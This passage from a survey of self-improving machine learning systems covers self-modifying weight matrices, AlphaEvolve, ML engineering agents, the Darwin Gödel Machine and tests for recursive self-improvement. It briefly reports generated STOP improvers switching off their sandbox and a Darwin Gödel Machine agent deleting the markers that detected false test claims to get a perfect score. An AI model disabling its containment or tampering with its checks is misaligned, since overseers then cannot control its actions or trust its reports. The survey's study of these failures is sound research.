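The function $\phi$ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to 1. The key $k_t$ determines what to change, the query $q_t$ determines what to change it to, and $\sigma(\beta_t)$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The symbol $\otimes$ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a rank-one change like the one in Schmidhuber's fast weights.

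Suppose the matrix has two columns, and the key puts nearly all its weight on the first and the query nearly all on the second. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first column moves halfway towards the second. If two entries in the first column are 0.2 and 0.6, and the corresponding entries in the second are 1.0 and 0, the first column's entries become 0.6 and 0.3. Some rows of the matrix produce the next key, query and learning rate, so the update also affects how the matrix changes itself at the next step.

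Irie and colleagues tested it on few-shot learning, in which a network sees a few labelled pictures from five classes and has to classify a new one. The baseline, DeltaNet, uses the older arrangement, in which a slow network with fixed weights changes a fast one. In the harder version of the test, the pictures change partway through from Omniglot's characters to photographs from Mini-ImageNet. The table shows the percentage classified correctly.

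| Test | DeltaNet | Self-modifying matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples | 62.7 | 61.4 |
| Omniglot, before the switch | 92.2 | 92.3 |
| Mini-ImageNet, after the switch | 50.4 | 53.3 |

The self-modifying matrix had no clear advantage on the standard tests. A system specialised in few-shot learning reached 67.1% on Mini-ImageNet with five examples. After the task switched, the self-modifying matrix did about three points better than DeltaNet. One would expect it to help there, because only the self-modifying matrix can change how it adapts when the task changes.

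It learned to do this through ordinary training. Gradient descent adjusted the starting matrix $W_0$ over many sequences. Each new sequence began from $W_0$ again, so the changes the matrix made to itself did not carry over. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix to learn several tasks in a row without forgetting the earlier ones. There, too, $W_0$ is the only part of the layer that gradient descent trains.

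### Removing the outer optimiser

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, tried to do without this outer training. Their network changes its own weights as it runs, without having been trained to do so by gradient descent or any other explicit optimiser. The system gives more computing time to versions of the network that have performed better, a method they call fitness monotonic execution. A version that makes a useful change to itself therefore gets more chances to change itself again.

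Kirsch and Schmidhuber also show that such a network has to reuse its weights for several purposes. As with hypernetworks, one output per weight would make the output layer larger than the network it controls. Here the output layer's own weights would need outputs too, so the weights would always outnumber the outputs. Using the same small set of weights to compute the changes for many parts of the network avoids this problem.

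The network learned to solve bandit problems, which require finding the most rewarding of several options by trial and error, and classic control tasks like pole balancing. Kirsch and Schmidhuber report that it also improved its own self-modifications. These tasks are far smaller than any that VeLO or DiscoRL handled, and the method still relied on selection, with a fixed rule allocating computing time according to rewards that people had defined. The method resembles Schmidhuber's 1987 proposal to evolve the mutation programs, but each candidate now contains the program that changes it.

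## Language models that propose changes to learning programs, from 2023

The evolutionary searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random, so most of their candidates were useless. Since 2023, researchers have had large language models write the changes instead. A model trained on a lot of human-written code can read a program and its results, then suggest an edit that at least makes sense.

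At a learning rate of 0.1, the two-weight network's steps keep overshooting the right answer. A random mutation might change the rate to 0.13 or delete the line that updates $b$. A trained controller like Zoph and Le's would need the scores of many runs before it chose lower rates more often, and it could only choose from its list. A language model can identify the overshooting from the log, because many texts about training describe it, and can write a few lines that lower the rate over time. But it tends to propose techniques people have already written about, and each proposal takes far more computation than a random mutation.

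Most of these systems use the same loop:

1. The system picks one or more earlier programs from a database, favouring those with good scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and asks the language model for an edit.
3. It applies the edit and runs the new program.
4. An evaluator scores the result.
5. The system stores the new program with its score and returns to step 1.

According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the language model generates variation, and the evaluator, which the user typically provides, serves as the fitness function. The language model therefore replaces mutation and crossover, while selection works much as it did in NEAT.

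### FunSearch

Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in December 2023. It evolved one short Python function inside a program that people had written. Its best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each direction. No three points in a cap set may lie on a line, and lines wrap around at the edges. The evolved function gave each point a priority, and the fixed program added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, while the largest previously known had 496.

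FunSearch needed millions of samples from its language model and a test that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve*, which describes FunSearch's successor, that FunSearch also gained nothing from larger language models.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language, and needs thousands of samples instead of millions. The user marks the blocks of code that may change, fills them with a working first version, and supplies a function that runs each candidate program and returns one or more scores.

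Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The language model reads the current version and its accuracy, then suggests adding layers and replacing Adam with AdamW. One edit changes the architecture, the update rule and a hyperparameter, which earlier AutoML systems usually searched separately.

The 2025 version used two language models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional better ones. The system ran candidates through increasingly difficult tests and dropped those that failed the early ones, much as successive halving does. Novikov and colleagues considered it practical to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. The system could also evolve some of the instructions in its own prompts, which it kept in a separate database. Unlike FunSearch, it worked better with stronger language models.

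The need for an automatic score rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. Cao and Yang note that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is automatic and takes little effort, and AlphaEvolve's mathematical results can be checked this way. On more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method applied twice.

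### A faster kernel and a slightly faster training run

The result closest to self-improvement is a speed-up in training Gemini, the family of language models that AlphaEvolve itself uses. Training Gemini involves very large matrix multiplications, which a low-level routine called a kernel splits into smaller pieces that fit on the chip. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for choosing the pieces, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

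Both figures can be right because the kernel accounts for only part of the training time. If it takes up a fraction $f$ of a run and becomes $s$ times as fast, the run gets shorter by

$$f\left(1 - \frac{1}{s}\right)$$

With $s = 1.23$, the bracket is 0.187, so a saving of 1% implies that the kernel took about 5% of the training time. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5%. The 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day, without improving the resulting model.

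AlphaEvolve also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another kernel in transformers, by up to 32.5%, but Google DeepMind doesn't report how much this speeds up a whole model.

Google's data centres assign jobs to machines, and a machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors that no job can use. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for placing jobs that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and by May 2025 the rule had been in use for over a year. In a hypothetical fleet of a million machines, that would be 7,000 machines. A search that tested 1,000 candidates at 100 machine-hours each would use 100,000 machine-hours, which the rule would recover in about 14 hours.

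The company that built the system reported all of these figures, and outsiders cannot check them. It compared the kernel rule with one its own experts designed, but did not report what the same engineers would have achieved with an ordinary automatic tuner and the same computing time.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in the design of the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days it found better rules for managing cached data, which had previously taken people months, and it cut unnecessary writing of data in Google's Spanner database by 20%. Klarna, a payments company, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. These are again gains in single components or single models, and the 2026 account does not update the 1% figure for Gemini. Google Cloud opened a preview of AlphaEvolve to selected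 customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

### Agents that do machine learning engineering

A machine learning engineering agent is given a description of the task and a folder of data. It writes all the code, including the code that prepares the data, and can use any method it can program. AutoML systems such as auto-sklearn instead start from a finished table of data and choose from a fixed list of algorithms.

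AIDE, from the company Weco AI, is one of the best-known designs. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a search over a tree of programs. At each step, AIDE drafts a new solution, repairs one that crashed, or makes a single change to one that works. It chooses greedily, by validation score. ML-Master, a later agent, also takes into account how often it has tried each branch, so that it returns to promising branches it has rarely tried.

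The standard test is MLE-bench, which OpenAI released in October 2024. It consists of 75 past Kaggle contests, and an agent earns a medal if its score would have earned one against the human competitors. The best combination at the time, OpenAI's o1-preview model with AIDE, won a medal in 16.9% of the contests. Many researchers now use MLE-bench Lite, a subset of 22 easier contests, in which the same combination won medals about 34% of the time. Recent scores therefore look better partly because the tasks are easier.

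*Frontis-MA1* (2026), from Frontis.AI and Tsinghua University, gives scores on MLE-bench Lite for systems from 2026. The last column is the average share of human competitors that each agent beat.

| Language model | Agent program | Contests with a medal | Humans beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 72.7% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | Claude Code | 72.7% | 85.7% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo-Max | 71.2% | 81.3% |
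| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 68.2% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 63.6% | 82.2% |
| Frontis-MA1 | OpenMLE-Evo | 60.6% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.6, the model Frontis-MA1 started from | OpenMLE-Evo | 39.4% | 58.3% |

The top three are nearly tied on medals. Frontis-MA1 ran each contest three times, for 66 attempts in total, so one more medal would have given it 72.7% as well. A language model's training data may also contain discussions of these old contests, including winning solutions.

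### Training the model that writes the edits

Most of these systems use a language model without training it further. Frontis-MA1 is an exception, a model with 35 billion weights whose developers trained it to write better edits. They assembled 5,758 tasks that a program can score, leaving out contests that overlap with MLE-bench. The model then learned to draft a program, improve one, repair one and combine two.

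In the first stage of training, the model imitated 26,259 successful programs and edits supplied by stronger models. In the second, it wrote its own programs, a sandbox ran them, and reinforcement learning made the successful ones more likely. Because a search keeps only its best program, this stage gave most weight to the best candidate in each group instead of rewarding every program that worked.

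The last two rows of the table differ only in the language model. Training the model raised the number of medals from 26 to 40 out of 66. Part of this gain came from the stronger models that supplied the training examples, rather than from the system's own experience. On ten tasks from published scientific papers, the trained model matched the published result on seven and the original model on five.

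The search program also affects the results. OpenMLE-Evo chooses the next program to edit based on that program's score, its improvement over its parent and the novelty of its method. With the Frontis-MA1 model, OpenMLE-Evo won 60.6% of medals, compared with 53.0% for AIRA-Evo, the search program it builds on. The enhanced version, OpenMLE-Evo-Max, also uses advice distilled from other public contests and runs its search on several processors at once, within the same total computing time.

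The results for other models are more mixed. With GLM-5.2, switching from Claude Code to OpenMLE-Evo raised the medal share from 59.1% to 62.1% but lowered the share of humans beaten from 79.5% to 70.7%, probably because more attempts ended without a valid submission.

The training loop makes Frontis-MA1 better at improving learning programs than the model it started from, but its developers froze it before these tests. Nobody has yet reported a second-generation model that learns from the first one's searches.

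### Wasted computing time

Au and colleagues examined how AIDE and ML-Master use their time. They ran both systems on nine contests with tabular data, ten times each, using the language model GPT-5-mini. Each run had two hours on 22 processor cores. They picked contests that opened after the model's training data ended, which reduces the risk that it had seen the solutions.

In AIDE's runs, 46% of steps hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run. If a call fails in one branch because a function no longer accepts some argument, that information isn't passed to the other branches, and they make the same mistake. Au and colleagues added a shared list of known errors and their fixes. Repeated bugs fell to 7.8% of steps, and runs with a valid submission rose from 73 of 90 to all 90. With the same language model, gold medals rose from 22 to 38 for AIDE and from 18 to 29 for ML-Master.

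The agents also often stopped before tuning their hyperparameters, even with plenty of time left. Adding instructions to tune raised AIDE's average score on seven of the nine contests, by as much as 0.39 on one of them. That 0.39 gain probably came mainly from fewer failed runs, not better models. Six of AIDE's ten original runs on this contest succeeded, with an average score of 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero gives an average of 0.58 across all ten runs, and adding 0.39 brings it to 0.97, about the same as the average of the original successful runs.

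In another test, Au and colleagues gave the agents a deliberately misleading analysis of the data. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and it affected the choice of input columns in only 5%. This low influence protected AIDE from being misled, but it suggests that a correct analysis would also have had little effect.

### Autoresearch against classical tuning

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a small program that applies the loop to training a language model. An agent edits the training script, trains a model of about 50 million weights for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the validation loss falls. The agent cannot edit the code that calculates this loss. Karpathy reported that about 20 changes found this way carried over to a larger model. Together, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, from 2.02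 hours to 1.80.

*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) points out that such agents would offer little beyond classical tools if they only adjusted numerical settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested them against those tools. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, such as depth, batch size and learning rates, and chose a range for each. The classical methods searched these ranges, while the code-editing agent could rewrite the script freely. Every method had 24 hours of training time on the same kind of processor and three runs with different random starts. Loss is in bits per byte of text, and lower is better.

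| Method | Best loss | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 | – |
| Language model choosing the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Code-editing agent (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Code-editing agent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur, a hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

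Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the stronger agent falls short of TPE, a method from 2011. But the difference of 0.0002 is less than a tenth of the spread between runs, so the result is better described as a tie. The comparison also leaves out the time the language model takes to write its proposals, which favours the agents.

When the smaller model could only pick values for the 14 settings, it did worse than random search. It kept trying values close to the previous ones. Other methods that relied on a language model moved too far from earlier values and proposed configurations too large for the processor's memory. One failed this way in 48% of its trials, although it had access to all earlier failures. Random search failed in 56% and TPE in 11%.

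The hybrid, Centaur, combines a language model with CMA-ES, which keeps a running estimate of where good settings lie and how they vary together. In 30% of the trials, the language model is given this estimate and the best results so far, and may replace the next proposal. CMA-ES updates its estimate from the result either way. With a language model of only 0.8 billion weights, the hybrid reached 0.9766. The Opus version's lead over TPE is about twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive with three runs each.

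This test suits classical methods, since people had already written a good script and exposed its important settings. A task that needs a new component would better suit a code-editing agent. The five-minute runs are a limitation for all the methods, because the best settings after five minutes may not be the best in a longer run. Frank Hutter, one of the researchers, helped develop SMAC and auto-sklearn, but the team published its code, so others can repeat the comparison.

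### ASI-ARCH and its disputed discoveries

In July 2025 Yixiu Liu and colleagues presented ASI-ARCH in *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. In this system, language models proposed new kinds of linear attention, wrote the code, trained small models and analysed the results. After 1,773 experiments and 20,000 GPU-hours, the researchers claimed to have found 106 architectures that beat the best existing designs. They also claimed a scaling law for scientific discovery, because the number of such architectures grew steadily with computing time.

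Other researchers disputed how much this showed. The leading designs beat hand-designed ones by only about one percentage point of average accuracy, in models with 340 million weights. Among 1,773 equally good candidates, the luckiest would score about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. If the standard deviation between training runs were 0.3 points, luck alone would put that candidate about one point ahead. Liu and colleagues retested promising designs at a larger size, which removes some of this luck, but picking the best of them adds some back.

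The count of 106 has the same weakness. A new design that is exactly as good as the old one will beat it in about half of single comparisons. A system that keeps generating minor variants of a good design will therefore produce "winners" in proportion to its computing time, which could create the claimed scaling law without any real progress. A language model's rating of each design also counted towards its score during the search.

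Retraining the top few designs and the hand-designed ones several times, with equal tuning and at a larger scale, would settle much of the dispute. Liu and colleagues released their code and architectures, so others can do this, but many teams release less. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found published code for 83% of them, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

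### STOP: improving the program that improves programs

So far, the language model has edited a learning program, and people have written the code that runs the search. That code is part of the scaffolding, or harness, which Chen and colleagues define as everything around the model that turns it into an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules. Scaffolding is ordinary code, so a language model can edit it too.

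Eric Zelikman and colleagues tried this in 2023 with STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer. It starts with a simple improver, a program that asks a language model for several better versions of some other program and returns the best. STOP then gives the improver its own source code to improve. The score of an improver $I$ is the average quality of the solutions it produces on a set of tasks $D$:

$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,\,s)\in D} u\big(I(u, s)\big)$$

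Each task has a starting solution $s$ and a function $u$ that scores solutions. If the current improver raises solutions to an average of 60 points and a rewritten version raises them to 70, the rewritten version replaces it and makes the next attempt. Schmidhuber had proposed the same kind of score in 1987 for programs that mutate other programs.

With GPT-4, the improvers got better on average over several rounds and also worked on tasks outside the set used for scoring. With the weaker GPT-3.5, their average performance fell from round to round. GPT-4 wrote improvers that used genetic algorithms, simulated annealing and other known search methods. Some of the generated improvers switched off the sandbox meant to contain the code they ran. Zelikman and colleagues didn't consider this full recursive self-improvement, because the language model's weights never changed.

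### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in May 2025, applies the idea to a complete coding agent. It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests:

1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants.
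3. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and suggests a change. The parent then makes this change to its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a small set of coding tasks, and a larger set if it does well.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench, in which an agent must fix bugs reported in public software and hidden tests check the fixes. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, compared with 20% for the first one. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had gained tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that generates several solutions and picks one.

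The language model stayed the same throughout, so the whole gain came from the scaffolding. Much of the gain carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent scored 19% and the best one scored 59.5%.

Two control experiments each removed one part of the method:

| Version | Best score on SWE-bench |
|---|---|
| First agent | 20% |
| Only the latest agent as parent, no archive | 23% |
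| First agent makes all the changes | 39% |
| Full system | 50% |

The control in the third row bears most directly on self-improvement. The first agent edited all the others, so better agents did no editing. The score still rose by 19 points, so the other 11 of the 30 points would be the effect of better editors. That difference is uncertain because the final scores rest on 200 tasks, which gives each a standard error of about 3.5 points and their difference one of about 5. The search also chose its best agent partly by its results on the tasks used for the final score. A full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, so repeating it many times is expensive.

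The archive had a larger effect than better editing. Without it, one bad change damaged every later agent. The archive let the search return to older agents, and some that had scored poorly became ancestors of the best ones.

The system also found a way to cheat, as EURISKO had with H59. The researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests, and they detected such claims with markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

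### Successors that can edit the editing procedure

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from October 2025, rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, because a high score on SWE-bench doesn't guarantee that an agent is good at editing agents. If agent A scores 40% and its descendants average 42%, while agent B scores 35% and its descendants average 48%, this method ranks B higher.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the instructions for analysing failures and suggesting changes stay fixed. *Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026, puts the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes in a single program, called a hyperagent, that can edit all of itself. The task therefore no longer has to resemble programming. The researchers tested the system on coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for simulated robots and grading solutions to mathematical olympiad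 problems.

The system did better than versions that could not change their editing procedure. It gave its own procedure a permanent memory and a record of which changes had worked, and these additions also helped when the researchers moved the procedure to a new kind of task. In the main experiments, the system still could not change the language model, the tests or the rule for choosing parents, which people had set.

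### Faster training code and rejected papers

Laboratories also measure how well their models improve training code. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reports tests in which successive Claude models had to speed up code that trains a small language model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. Anthropic designed and ran the tests on its own models, so the results are self-reported.

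The 52-fold speedup is for one small program, and code can speed up that much only if it starts far from optimal. Google's engineers had already optimised Gemini's training code heavily, and a better kernel saved 1% there. The series is good evidence that the models' skill at this task grew quickly, but it doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic develops new models. According to Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's essay describes choosing which problems matter as the remaining bottleneck, even though Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026.

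Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested the wider task in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the resulting papers and rejected both. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may judge a rival answer harshly. Still, this evaluation covered whether the experiments answered the question and supported the conclusions, which running time doesn't measure.

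## Do these systems improve themselves?

Researchers disagree about what self-improvement means, so the answer depends partly on the definition. The loosest definitions include ordinary hyperparameter search, while no system yet meets the strictest ones.

### Competing definitions

In a 2015 paper on self-improving software, Roman Yampolskiy distinguishes between self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. A computer virus that rewrites itself to escape detection modifies itself without getting better at anything. A program that adjusts itself to run faster on a particular machine improves itself, but only within the limits of its design. Recursive self-improvement requires the program to get better at improving itself.

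*From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu et al., 2026) omits that last requirement. It calls a system recursive if the system modifies itself, keeps the changes, and uses the changed version for later tasks and modifications. An agent that adds notes to its memory can qualify, even if it never gets better at writing notes. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2026) calls its safety-training loop recursive, although only the model changes and the search procedure and evaluation stay fixed.

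Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, from open-ended self-improvement, which can also change the evaluation criteria. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe the bounded kind.

Other definitions cover more than a single system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) includes any process in which AI helps to develop better AI, which then helps more. It lists architecture search and automated hyperparameter tuning as weak recursive loops that are arguably already running. In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, Eric Drexler treats the whole research process, including the people, as the system that improves. One of his examples is software that calculates gradients automatically. Researchers once derived gradients by hand for each family of models. Automating this let many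 more people build neural networks, some of which now help to write research software.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology in history counts as self-improving if it only has to contribute to its own improvement. Blacksmiths, for example, used hammers to make better hammers. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* associates full recursive self-improvement with systems that can build their own successors entirely.

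Genewein and colleagues would therefore class Zoph and Le's architecture search as a weak recursive loop, Drexler as a small part of a larger one, and Chen and colleagues as bounded refinement. It falls far short of Anthropic's standard. Experiments can't settle these disagreements, which are partly about words, but they can settle narrower questions about what got better.

### Five claims and the comparisons they need

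Luo and colleagues divide the subject into five claims, each with a comparison that would establish it. Evidence for one claim does not establish the claims below it in the table.

| Claim | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Better behaviour | The system before and after a change, on the same task |
| Benefit to later learning | The same learner, trained with and without something the system has kept |
| Better procedure | Identical learners, trained by the old and the new procedure |
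| Better improver (R1) | The improver with and without what it learned from earlier repairs, on new problems |
| Improver that improves itself (R2) | A self-revision made with that knowledge, against one made without it and against the unrevised improver |

A repair is a change made in response to a failure, such as lowering a learning rate because training diverged. A system that makes repairs by a fixed rule can improve its learners for years without passing R1, because the rule itself does not get better at making repairs.

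In symbols, $I^{K}(F)$ is the learning procedure that improver $I$ produces for new problems $F$ when it has knowledge $K$. $J$ is the test score of the learners that this procedure trains. With $K_0$ for the knowledge before earlier repairs and $K_1$ for the knowledge after them, R1 requires

$$J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big) > J\big(I^{K_0}(F)\big)$$

For R2, the improver reads the records $H$ of some further repairs and revises itself. The result is a new improver, $\rho_K(I, H)$, where $K$ is the knowledge it could use while making the revision. The requirement is

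$$J\big(\rho_{K_1}(I^{K_1}, H)(F)\big) > \max\Big\{J\big(I^{K_1}(F)\big),\; J\big(\rho_{K_0}(I^{K_1}, H)(F)\big)\Big\}$$

The new improver has to beat its parent, so a revision that changes nothing fails. It also has to beat the revision the same parent makes without its acquired knowledge. Otherwise the gain might come entirely from the new records or from abilities the improver had at the start.

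### A case that passes R1 and fails R2

Suppose an agent writes training scripts for image classifiers and keeps notes on which changes helped. After it has worked on fifty datasets, researchers test it on ten new ones. They then give it records of some further repairs and let it rewrite its own code twice from the same starting point, once with its notes and once without them. Both rewritten versions have the notes for the final test.

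| Version of the agent | Average accuracy of its classifiers |
|---|---|
| Original agent, without notes | 80% |
| Original agent, with notes | 84% |
| Agent rewritten with its notes available | 85% |
| Agent rewritten with its notes withheld | 85% |

The notes raise accuracy from 80% to 84% on new datasets, so the agent passes R1. Rewriting its code adds one percentage point, with or without the notes. The agent fails R2 because its accuracy with both, 85%, is not greater than the larger of 84% and 85%.

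The notes may not have helped because they are about training classifiers (learning rates and image sizes), while the rewrite changed how the agent divides its computing time among candidates. The agent could keep rewriting itself usefully, but its experience would not improve the rewrites. It would have passed if the version rewritten with notes had reached 87% and the difference had held up over repeated runs.

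### Where each family stands

In the next table, "yes" means at least one comparison supports the claim. "No" means the design leaves the improver unchanged. "Suggestive" means the results fit the claim, but the experiment lacked the control needed to rule out other explanations.

| System | Better behaviour | Benefit to later learning | Better procedure | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperNEAT | Yes | Untested | Adaptive version only | No | No |
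| Hypernetworks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperparameter search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable for auto-sklearn | No |
| Zoph and Le's controller | Yes | Yes | Yes, narrowly | Untested | No |
| Self-trained optimisers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggestive | Suggestive |
| AlphaEvolve | Yes | Untested | Yes | Untested | Untested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suggestive | Partly controlled |

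HyperNEAT's networks get better at their tasks, but NEAT mutates and selects CPPNs by the same rules throughout. Adaptive HyperNEAT also evolves the rules by which a network learns during its task, which counts as improving the learning procedure. Hypernetworks can improve the learning procedure too. Weights from a graph hypernetwork speed up later training, and SHINE prepares a language model for a new text better than brief fine-tuning does. However, researchers freeze the hypernetwork before anyone uses it.

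For the other systems, the classification is open to argument.

**auto-sklearn.** Bayesian optimisation learns from its own trials, but it needs a new surrogate model for each dataset. auto-sklearn also keeps a list of configurations that worked on earlier datasets, and its searches on new datasets did better with the list than without it. That test is close to the R1 comparison because it runs the same improver on new problems with and without the results of earlier searches.

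The argument against counting it is that auto-sklearn's developers compiled the list and users' searches don't add to it. Luo and colleagues also distinguish retrieving an old fix from learning a principle that transfers to new kinds of failure. auto-sklearn retrieves old fixes, though it chooses ones from similar datasets. It cannot reach R2 this way because a list of configurations cannot rewrite the search program.

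Zoph and Le's controller learns from the scores of its earlier proposals, so its weights hold knowledge about which designs work. Luo and colleagues still count it as a learned part of the procedure and not as an improver, because it changes the learner rather than the rules for collecting data, judging results or computing updates. The distinction is a fine one, since a controller that proposed learning rates instead of layers would count as an improver while working in exactly the same way.

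A better reason for withholding R1 is that the controller proposed networks for the same dataset it had learned from. To test R1, researchers would have to compare a trained controller with an untrained one on a new dataset, giving both the same small budget. The controller's designs did work on new data, but this shows only that the designs themselves were useful there.

**Self-trained optimisers.** The optimisers that trained one another in 2021 made faster progress as they improved. This pattern would be expected under R2, but Metz and colleagues reported no control in which the trainers were frozen. Even that control would not fully meet the R2 standard. An agent's notes can be withheld without changing its code, but an optimiser's knowledge is in its weights, so restoring the earlier weights gives a different parent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that systems of this kind need their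 own control.

**AlphaEvolve.** The possible loop runs through Gemini, which writes AlphaEvolve's suggestions and takes 1% less time to train because of a kernel that AlphaEvolve improved. To show recursion, Google would have to compare AlphaEvolve using a Gemini model trained with the new kernel against AlphaEvolve using one trained without it, giving both models the same training time. Spending the saved time on more training would change the model's ability to suggest edits by far less than the usual variation between runs, so the loop may exist but be too weak to measure.

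The full Darwin Gödel Machine scored higher than the control in which the first agent made all the changes. Luo and colleagues call this the closest analogue of R2 that they found. Better agents may therefore be better at making changes, but the comparison doesn't identify which of their acquired tools or records was responsible.

### Other tests of improved improvers

Luo and colleagues collect similar controls from a few later systems. One of these, Hyperagents, was tested on writing reward functions for a simulated four-legged robot. Its median test score was 0.372 when it could revise its own editing procedure and 0.213 when that procedure stayed fixed, with five runs of each. The improved procedure also helped with grading olympiad mathematics, where the original produced no improvement.

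AIDE² gave a less encouraging result. A fixed agent rewrote the code of a research agent, and the seven accepted changes also helped on four other benchmarks. When the improved agent then did the rewriting, the final score was 0.780, compared with 0.782 when a human-designed agent did it. The improved agent was better at research tasks but had no measurable advantage at producing further improvements.

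The Huxley-Gödel Machine's developers found a similar gap. An agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly with the quality of its modified descendants, at 0.27 to 0.44. A score pooled over an agent's descendants correlated more strongly, at 0.63 to 0.78. These results suggest that an agent can be good at a task without being as good at improving a system, even when both consist of writing code, which is a problem for Good's argument.

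### Does a fixed outer rule disqualify a system?

Every system in the table has some outer rule that people wrote and the system cannot change. A system can have such a rule and still improve itself, as people do. A scientist's brain learns by biological rules that she did not choose and cannot rewrite, yet she gets better at research, and some of what she learns, such as statistics, makes her better at learning more.

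Luo and colleagues accept this point. Their criterion is whether the component that makes the revisions changes with experience, and they allow human goals, a fixed experiment runner and independent safety limits around it. A language model could pass R1 if a fixed recipe fine-tunes it on records of its own repairs. But a program whose programmers change its code every week passes neither test.

The objection is right that having a fixed rule doesn't disqualify a system. The important difference is how much the rule lets the system learn. A scientist's learning rules let her acquire methods that nobody had invented when she was born, while the rule that trains Zoph and Le's controller can only shift probabilities among the entries on a list. Because that is a matter of degree, there is good reason to compare results under R1 and R2 instead of inspecting a design for fixed parts.

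A fixed evaluator can even be an advantage. EURISKO's heuristic H59 and the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that deleted the markers both raised their scores by interfering with how they were judged. Open-ended improvement, as Chen and colleagues define it, would allow such changes, and the definition does not ensure that the new criteria are better.

### When gains compound

A system can pass R2 and still improve very little in total. Suppose the first round of improvement gives a gain of $g$, and each later round gives $r$ times the gain of the round before it. If $r$ is below 1, all the gains together come to

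$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

The gains here are log-gains, the natural logarithms of the factors by which ability grows. Successive log-gains add up, and small ones are close to ordinary percentages. With $g = 10\%$ and $r = 0.5$, the total is 20%, which multiplies the original ability by 1.22, however long the process runs.

| $r$ | Ability after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
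|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| 0.9 | 1.51 | 1.92 | 2.72 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 2.72 | None |
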